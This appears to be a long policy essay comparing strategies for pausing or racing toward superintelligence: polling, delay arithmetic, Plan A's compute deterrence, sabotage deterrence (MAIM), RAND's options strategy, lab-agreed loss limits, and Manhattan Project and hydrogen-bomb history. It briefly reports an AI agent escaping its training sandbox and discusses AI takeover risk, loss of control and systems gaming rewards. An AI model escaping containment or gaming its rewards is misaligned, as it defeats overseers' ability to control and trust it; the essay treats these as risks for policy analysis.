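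This kind of restraint depends heavily on how competently governments carry it out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives one author's estimate that the chance of a great future is 95% if governments carry out ten years of Plan A well, 50% if they only impose harsh limits on compute for ten years, and 20% if they do not slow down at all. The author also thinks a badly run pause could be worse than none, because it might use up the political will and the lead over others while the world's stock of chips kept growing. Aschenbrenner worries that a government project would be incompetent, and Plan A would require more of governments, and for longer, than his Project would.

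### Public opinion on a halt

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but support for a ban depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, and mostly asked them to choose between two policies. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to having no rules by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

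Polls that offer no middle option find more support for stopping. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, Verasight surveyed 1,509 US adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It found that 67% supported halting work, until regulation was stronger, on AI that could do most tasks better than people, while 16% were opposed. The question did not mention China or any downside of pausing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, published in October 2025, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe, and only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

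Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of US adults surveyed between 17 and 23 February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. On this evidence, the United States lacks the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement requires before anyone builds superintelligence. But voters prefer standards to a ban by three to one, so their views may be closer to Plan A's regulated slowdown than to an outright prohibition.

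### The cost of delay

A halt would postpone whatever good superintelligence might do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, fairly present the argument that AI acting as people intended could cure diseases, slow ageing and greatly speed up economic growth, and that it is better to have these benefits sooner.

Suppose that developers could build superintelligence now or in ten years, and that a safe one would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Suppose also that building it now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 5%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, building now means 820 million expected deaths. Waiting means 300 million deaths that a safe superintelligence would have prevented, plus a 5% chance of killing the other 7.9 billion people, which adds 395 million expected deaths. The total is 695 million,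 so waiting saves about 125 million expected lives.

That margin is small. If the extra years reduced the risk only to 7%, waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented. The same is true if superintelligence would prevent every death, because a ten-year wait would then lead to 600 million preventable deaths before anyone took the remaining risk. A fragile agreement also changes the result. The AI Futures Project estimates a chance of about 50% that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If half of all agreements collapsed near the end and the risk went back to 10%, waiting would lead to about 890 million deaths.

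With Lifland's figures, the comparison is no longer close. If an AI takeover killed everyone, racing would lead to about 6.2 billion expected deaths and Plan A to about 2.5 billion, including those from a ten-year wait. So the disagreement over delay is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much time would help. These estimates leave out economic growth, which would count against waiting, and future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse.

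Advocates of restraint also deny that slowing down means giving up the benefits. Aguirre expects Tool AI to transform medicine and science. Kokotajlo says that even if AI stayed at its present level, its effects would be as large as the internet's over 20 years. Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten, promising accelerationists a cure for cancer by 2035 and faster growth than they ask for. His promise relies on Plan A's economic forecasts, which include growth of about 50% in a single year. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute suspected that any supposedly realistic scenario with such growth is "science fantasy". Alexander's argument also applies to Plan A in particular, since a complete shutdown would never create the expert-level AI that is supposed to find the cures.

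Alexander accepts that waiting has dangers besides lost cures. The longer superintelligence takes, the longer people face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other risks that it might help them avoid. He thinks a delay of decades could still be justified, but not one of centuries.

### If only one country stops

A country that stopped alone might give the lead to a less careful one. None of the four proposals has the United States stop permanently while China continues, and Plan A starts with a joint deal for this reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They deny that China is certain to race, and argue that one country's actions affect the other's choices.

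Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project reasons that Chinese companies would have less capable American models whose outputs they could train on, and that there would be fewer advanced algorithms to leak. This argument is good while China is behind but weakens as China catches up. A pause at home would also shrink the American lead, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned. Regulating first therefore makes more sense as an opening offer than as a lasting policy.

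A joint slowdown would also shrink the leading country's advantage. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says the United States would go from ten times China's AI compute to less than twice as much by 2040, and public research would give China the best algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win. Forethought fears that this could end in a single global dictatorship, but still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance.

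### A rush at the end

Plan A holds back software while the world goes on building chips. Forethought compares the chips to dry tinder, because they would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal failed. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also use any dangerous algorithms that researchers had published but regulators had banned. Fear of such a sudden breakout might tempt a government to move first.

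Plan A addresses the problem with "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. Each country could then easily destroy the other's machines if the deal broke down, and neither could defend its own. Plan A predicts that owners would wreck their own data centres rather than let a rival capture them, which would put both sides back roughly where they started without a war.

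Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would give the order to destroy the data centres. Nuclear deterrence has worked without either side carrying out its threat, but here at least one side would have to. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between joining the race and destroying the data centres on both sides. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. Joining the race might look like the better option to China's leaders unless they were still convinced that an intelligence explosion could kill them too.

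How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If a race starting today were 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster one later could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could cause the explosion it is meant to prevent.

A complete shutdown could also end in a rush to build more capable systems, with less safety work done because researchers would have had less advanced systems to study while capabilities stood still. Forethought suggests a third arrangement, in which countries stop building chips and slowly improve the software. This has drawbacks too, because secret projects can get hold of leaked algorithms more easily than data centres, and systems that improve through new algorithms may be harder to oversee than larger versions of familiar ones. Forethought leans towards starting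 this way because it is easier to reverse, since governments could later allow more data centres but would find it very hard to tear down those already built.

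## Courses between the two

Plan A would let the United States and China threaten each other's data centres under a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers can already do this without a treaty, and that the threat should keep them from racing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that China would act against an American Manhattan Project for AI before it could succeed. They also think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it.

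### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They consider a country that begins an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They think the country would probably lose control of the process, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it might gain a decisive advantage and have its rivals at its mercy. Either outcome would endanger the rivals, so they have good reason to stop the project before they know which it will be.

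Rival states also have the means to sabotage an AI project, which depends on chips, cooling, electricity and staff whose phones and chat accounts a spy agency can hack. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so sabotage can be mistaken for bad luck. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. A government that understands this should expect to lose its project before completion, and so has little reason to start.

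Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their possible responses known in advance, as a ladder of increasing severity. The ladder starts with espionage against developers. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often. Their model for this is Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's uranium enrichment. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. The most severe steps are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they deny that they are advocating any attack.

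MAIM keeps much of mobilisation. Each state has a named rival and spends heavily on intelligence, cyberweapons, military drones and domestic chip factories. MAIM also keeps the main result of restraint, since nobody builds superintelligence while the standoff lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count it as racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides.

One objection is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger in the use of a nuclear weapon, but a bid for dominance in AI may have no obvious beginning. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people, but that distinction is already becoming less clear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development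 in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It is unclear whether a rival should act at 50% or at 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable, which in effect lets the most nervous government set the threshold.

They reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. AI systems might even do the inspections and report only whether the site complied, though they call this speculative. The answer is reasonable, but states would first have to agree on what to inspect and what counts as a violation, and that would mean negotiating much of the treaty that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

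A second difficulty is that states can only sabotage projects they can find. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that advanced AI needs very large data centres, that satellites can easily spot undeclared ones, and that saboteurs would have years to attack an underground site during its construction. This is convincing as long as the leading projects need enormous amounts of compute. But Hendrycks and colleagues allow that such projects may need less in the distant future, and Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms are likely to bring this about. Destroying a data centre also leaves intact the algorithms and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Sabotage may therefore delay a determined state only until it finds more chips.

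The most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable. The sealed, heavily guarded data centres that Aschenbrenner wants would bring that situation closer. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that can stop terrorists and disloyal insiders, but they think keeping out a superpower is implausible and that trying would make escalation more likely. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit their defences against each other's missiles. That treaty lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew. Moreover, if China can sabotage a data centre, it can probably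 steal from it too, and few governments would willingly accept that.

To keep a conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues would build data centres far from cities, publish the escalation ladder and improve cyberweapons so that nobody needs missiles. They prefer covert attacks, but deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat. A state whose training run fails for no visible reason may try again, and it may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. A threat of open attack avoids this confusion but is harder to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, even though it was far stronger, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

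*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an article from a RAND newsletter, accepts that a great power might start a preventive war if it feared that a rival was close to superintelligence. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats. MAIM is more persuasive as a warning that a government planning a Manhattan Project should expect sabotage than as a system that governments could rely on for years.

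### Keeping options open

Hendrycks and colleagues are confident about how rival states will behave, whereas RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (September 2026) starts from the premise that little is known. Clark reports that its "Freedom of Action" strategy aims both to preserve America's ability to secure an advantage over other countries and to ensure "humanity's survival with agency". It therefore addresses the threat to the state and the threat to the species in the same plan.

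RAND would have the United States invest in four areas:

- **A "human-AI ecosystem".** The government would pay for AI safety research and for tools that keep people in charge of decisions. It would also work on sharing the benefits of AI and preparing society for disruption.
- **A security architecture for AI.** Officials would learn what the most advanced systems at home and abroad can do and how much compute lies behind them. They would also develop technology for verifying possible agreements and train people who could regulate the industry.
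- **The existing national security agencies.** These would prepare for the changes AI brings and learn to exploit its capabilities.
- **The ability of citizens, companies and governments to respond.** This includes better information for decision-makers, wider knowledge of AI and "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

The case for spreading the money this way comes from comparing seven simpler strategies. The United States could try to dominate AI and suppress competitors, develop superintelligence jointly with a group of countries that includes China, or prepare for AI through voluntary commitments and independent testing. It could seek a verified global moratorium. It could stop its own most advanced work and prevent others from continuing, destroying foreign programmes if necessary. RAND calls this deterrence, but it is more one-sided than MAIM. If everything else failed, the country could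 build hardened, self-sufficient settlements so that some people would survive and keep control over their own lives. Or it could accelerate, in the belief that markets and rapid experimentation will make AI safe as it develops.

Which of these courses is best depends on five unknowns: how soon AI's dangers will outweigh its benefits, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes by controlling technology. An attempt at dominance makes sense only if a decisive advantage is possible and America could keep it, while a cooperative moratorium requires that restraint be feasible. If governments cannot suppress AI programmes, some countries can keep developing AI while others hold back.

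When nobody can put reliable odds on these answers, it makes sense to invest in work that would be useful under several of them. Washington could use data on China's compute to judge how long it could pause for safety work without falling behind in a race, or to check whether China was cheating under an agreement. Safety research is valuable in both cases. Verification technology would be of little use to a country that was racing, but it takes time to develop, and a government that waited for a promising negotiation before starting might have no way of checking the deal.

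Other RAND researchers had been moving in this direction. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compared six strategies and recommended "no-regret" steps as a foundation. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also favour a security architecture, but a global one that would keep competing powers stable enough to build a human-AI ecosystem. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would make the country more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course AI took, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

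Preparing for both a race and a deal could make the race more likely. Chinese officials would see American security agencies learning to exploit AI and watching Chinese developers more closely, and could not know that Washington was only keeping its options open. The security dilemma applies here too, but much more to some of the spending than to the rest. Overhauling the American armed forces around AI gives China a reason to speed up, while an American breakthrough in verification or in controlling AI systems does not, and the United States could share such a breakthrough.

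Politics at home may be the larger danger. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly matches the acceleration strategy. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. If Congress funded only the military part of RAND's plan, it would create a better-organised race. Funding the whole plan would probably not make a race more likely than current policy does, and would at least give a future president the means to stop.

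However, none of the four investments slows AI down, and options can expire. If holding back is easier to reverse than going ahead, as Smyth argued about the hydrogen bomb, a country that wanted to keep its options open might slow the most dangerous work while it prepared. RAND's plan combines the spending of mobilisation and the ambition to stay ahead with the tools of restraint, but includes no commitment to use those tools.

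### Limits that developers set

Some people building AI want to slow down sooner. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly thought they could not safely slow the race by themselves, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that month that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd once one grasped the stakes.

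OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on its own from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access. The episode shows that a company can halt its most valuable work when something goes wrong. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

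Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed on 30 November that all the leading companies accept limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. As under mobilisation, companies would keep competing and building, though without a state in command. The proposal also borrows from restraint the idea of a moratorium that lasts until developers meet certain conditions. Altman and Brockman do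 not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They do suggest a measure, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model first learns by predicting the next token, or fragment of text, in a huge collection of documents. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. Lower numbers mean better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability these models gave to the right token rose from roughly 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

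Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability reaches about 50%. He does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not yet be testing for them. He therefore wants companies to agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). His example is a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer.

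Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it also falls when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. An employee of METR, an independent AI evaluator, made this point in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The major weakness of loss is that it covers only the first stage of training. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well and teaches it to solve problems and write code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number, and a cap would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

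The figures for four OpenAI models, taken from Kaplan's reply by oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how much loss can miss:

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Anthropic's index of overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours tracking the measure, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's level of loss, they could have made most of the progress of those years without exceeding that limit by much.

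Companies could also change the score without changing what the model knows. Loss is an average per token, and each company has its own way of dividing text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token lower. If a model with a loss of 0.76 used a sixth fewer tokens for the same passage and predicted the whole passage equally well, its loss would be 0.91. A model capable of new mathematics would then have the same score as GPT-4. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but a company could still choose training data that left its model weak on the kind of text in the test, or change the format of the test. At present, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot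 compare the results.

A limit among competitors works only if each believes that it restrains the others. If the measure is easy to game, a company that respects the purpose of the limit loses ground to one that merely reports an acceptable number. Every company can foresee this, so even those that would prefer to stop have a reason to find a way around the rule. They would then be racing again while the public believed they had slowed down. Kaplan's third drawback makes this worse, because he thinks that shifting effort into reinforcement learning, where systems can learn to game their rewards, may be more dangerous than improving the first stage.

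Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, design a limit on the compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. They assume that companies will try to relabel their work to avoid the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they would exempt some safety research and product development so that companies could still spend compute on making AI safer. A compute limit covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, but it misses gains from better algorithms, which measuring loss would catch.

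Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but they would also leave more room for argument over when a company had reached a limit. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators would also have to check the measurements, since the estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research relied on ratings by the company's own models.

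## What mobilisation achieved and cost in the nuclear age

Many proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear age. Gibbons reports that in February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Between 1942 and the early 1960s the United States mobilised several times against a nuclear danger. It usually got the weapons it wanted, sometimes sooner than its own experts expected, but it was much worse at working out what its rival was doing.

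### The race with Germany

The Manhattan Project grew out of fear of a Nazi bomb. Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other refugee scientists raised the alarm. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists knew whatever the Americans knew, which was roughly true, and wrongly concluded that Germany would be building a bomb. At about the time the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare. They also expected to win the war before anyone could finish one, according to Physics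 Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*.

The American project was little more than plans in late 1942 but had 125,310 workers in June 1944. Because so many people quit or lost their jobs, the total who worked on it before the end of the war was much higher, at about 485,000, or one American in 250, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to the figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. More than four-fifths of that went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, took about 4%. But the whole project used less than 1% of US war spending, so the country could afford it as a precaution.

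The Allies slowly gathered evidence that Germany had no serious atomic bomb programme. British intelligence had a spy in German scientific publishing and could easily track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but would not treat this as final while any doubt remained. By June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was telling congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the advancing troops and searched German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. According to Wellerstein, Groves seems not to have been entirely convinced until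 the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

Groves had a point, because an intelligence service can hardly prove that a secret programme does not exist, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. But if any remaining doubt justifies full speed, there will almost never be grounds to stop. By the time the doubt had gone, the project had another target, Japan, which had no bomb to deter. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* recounts how the project's leaders then became fixed on ending Japanese aggression with a show of destruction. Almost nobody in Congress or the press knew enough to question the idea.

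Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation, was the only scientist to leave once it was clear there was no race with Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a file accusing him of spying, which he refuted. They insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

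Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. Some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Rotblat was writing 40 years afterwards and did not claim to remember Groves's exact words. But his account of his colleagues is easy to believe, because the project would carry on unless somebody stopped it, so none of them had to decide to continue, and the one man who objected had orders to keep quiet.

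A committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, did put its objections in writing. In June 1945 *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) told the government that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so fast. The committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Even if a race was inevitable, the committee argued, the United States should start it as late as possible and keep its rivals unsure whether a bomb would work at all, because it would need five or six years to build a really substantial stockpile.

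A panel of scientists that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, rejected a demonstration of the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the panel thought no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. Historians still disagree over how much the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki contributed to Japan's surrender.

Franck and his colleagues were right about the timetable. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American one. But the case for delay depended on secrecy that had already failed, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed detailed information about Los Alamos to Moscow. When Stalin ordered a crash programme, its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, chose the same route as the Manhattan Project, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. The United States had won the race to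 build a bomb after Germany dropped out, and had unintentionally given the Soviet Union much of what it needed for the arms race that followed.

### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, though it gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of success within five years. Its members objected to the weapon itself. Once a fission bomb could ignite the fusion fuel, engineers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its size. The six scientists who signed the majority annex feared that it might become "a weapon of genocide". In the minority annex, Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The committee also doubted that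 the hydrogen bomb would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs. It did favour research on boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient.

Truman rejected this advice at the end of January 1950, and the programme beat the committee's forecast by more than two years. In March 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion of any size. The main tests followed within five years:

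| Date | Test | Yield in megatons | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 | The first true hydrogen bomb, a device weighing over 50 tons |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 0.5 | The largest pure fission bomb ever built |
| August 1953 | Joe-4 (Soviet) | 0.4 | A bomb with some fusion fuel, in a design that could not reach megatons |
| March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 | A hydrogen bomb that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft |
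| November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet) | a few | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

Oppenheimer, who chaired the committee and signed the majority annex, told a security hearing in 1954 that he could not imagine the committee's report having the same tone if the members had known in 1949 what they learned by early 1951. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards. Some support for restraint had evidently depended on the bomb looking difficult to build.

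Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later examined whether the United States would have been safe if Truman had followed the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he assumes that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead anyway, and that its Joe-4 test of August 1953 would have provoked an American crash programme. That programme would have had better computers than were available in 1950, as well as results from the boosting experiments. York thinks it would have tested a device like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests its own in November 1955, as it really did, so the two countries test at about the same time. In the case he thinks most likely, the Soviet test slips to 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists have not learned from Mike that a much better design exists.

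Neither case looks dangerous for the United States. A country needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the Americans would have had bombs like King in the meantime. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) also puts the 1955 stockpiles at 3,057 nuclear weapons for the United States and 200 for the Soviet Union. York saw another benefit in a delay, which might have left the matter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He put their chance of success at much less than even, but thought it worth a small risk.

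Mike may also have helped Soviet scientists more directly. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990 that its fallout could have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression. British scientists learned this from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955. Soviet scientists later claimed that they had bungled their analysis of Mike, and Wellerstein leaves the matter open.

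Andrei Sakharov, who did much of the design work on the Soviet bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, disagreed with York. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that nothing would have stopped Stalin and his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and that they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness and exploited it as soon as they could. The dates support his first point, since the Soviet Union set up a group to design a hydrogen bomb in June 1948 (according to the biographical website sakharov.space), 19 months before Truman's decision. But Sakharov was also defending his own past. The biologist Max Perutz, in *Patriotic Work*, a review of the memoirs, found no sign that he had ever asked whether it was wise to give such weapons to the men who ran the country.

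If Sakharov was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted and the majority's hope of setting an example would probably both have failed. York's argument would still hold, because he had already assumed that the Soviet Union would not hold back. To refute him, a critic would have to show what Stalin could have gained from a short lead in hydrogen bombs while facing a far larger American arsenal. Stalin also died in March 1953, more than two years before the Soviet Union had a true hydrogen bomb.

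York's dates are easier to dispute. Teller and Ulam found their design while making calculations for a test that was itself a response to the Soviet bomb. Wellerstein, who largely agrees with York, doubts that they would have found it without such work. Without a crash programme the Americans might have needed longer than York allows, and any president would have found a Soviet lead of a year or two very hard to defend. That lead would probably not have changed the balance of power, given the weapons the United States already had.

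Neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. An essay in The New York Review of Books suggests they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. In a later book, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), York wrote more broadly that he thought the United States, being richer and more inventive, had driven the arms race substantially faster than its own security required.

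### Warning the public and rearming

People on both sides of the hydrogen-bomb debate wanted the government to tell the public more. The General Advisory Committee had asked it to declassify enough information to explain publicly what the weapon would do and why the country preferred not to build it. In the 1950s, however, officials who warned of the danger usually asked for more arms at the same time.

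When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, he also ordered a review of American strategy. The result was NSC-68, a secret paper of April 1950 written mainly by Paul Nitze, a State Department official. Nitze and his colleagues expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, enough to do terrible damage in a surprise attack, and they called for a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. They wrote that success depended on everyone recognising that "the cold war is in fact a real war". Dean Acheson, then Secretary of State, later admitted that the paper's purpose had been to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" and that he and his colleagues had made their points "clearer than truth".

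NSC 68 forecast the number of Soviet bombs quite well, judging by Wellerstein's figure of 200 for 1955. Its account of Soviet intentions was much more speculative, but it mattered more because it was the reason for treating the growth of the stockpile as a deadline for being ready for war. Truman hesitated over the expense until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American military spending then more than tripled within three years, although only part of the increase paid for the fighting in Korea.

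James Conant, the president of Harvard, had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb. In December 1950 he helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of prominent citizens who campaigned for rearmament, military service for all young men and more American troops in Europe. He thought these positions were consistent, because an army in Europe would make the United States less dependent on weapons that he thought nobody should build.

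Oppenheimer hoped that frankness would have a calming effect. In January 1953 a panel that he chaired for the State Department urged the government to be candid with Americans about the arms race. In July he argued publicly that a 20,000th American bomb would not in any deep strategic sense offset a 2,000th Soviet one. He believed that people who knew the numbers would see how little more bombs could add to their safety. But he and his panel also asked for stronger air defences, which would require new military spending.

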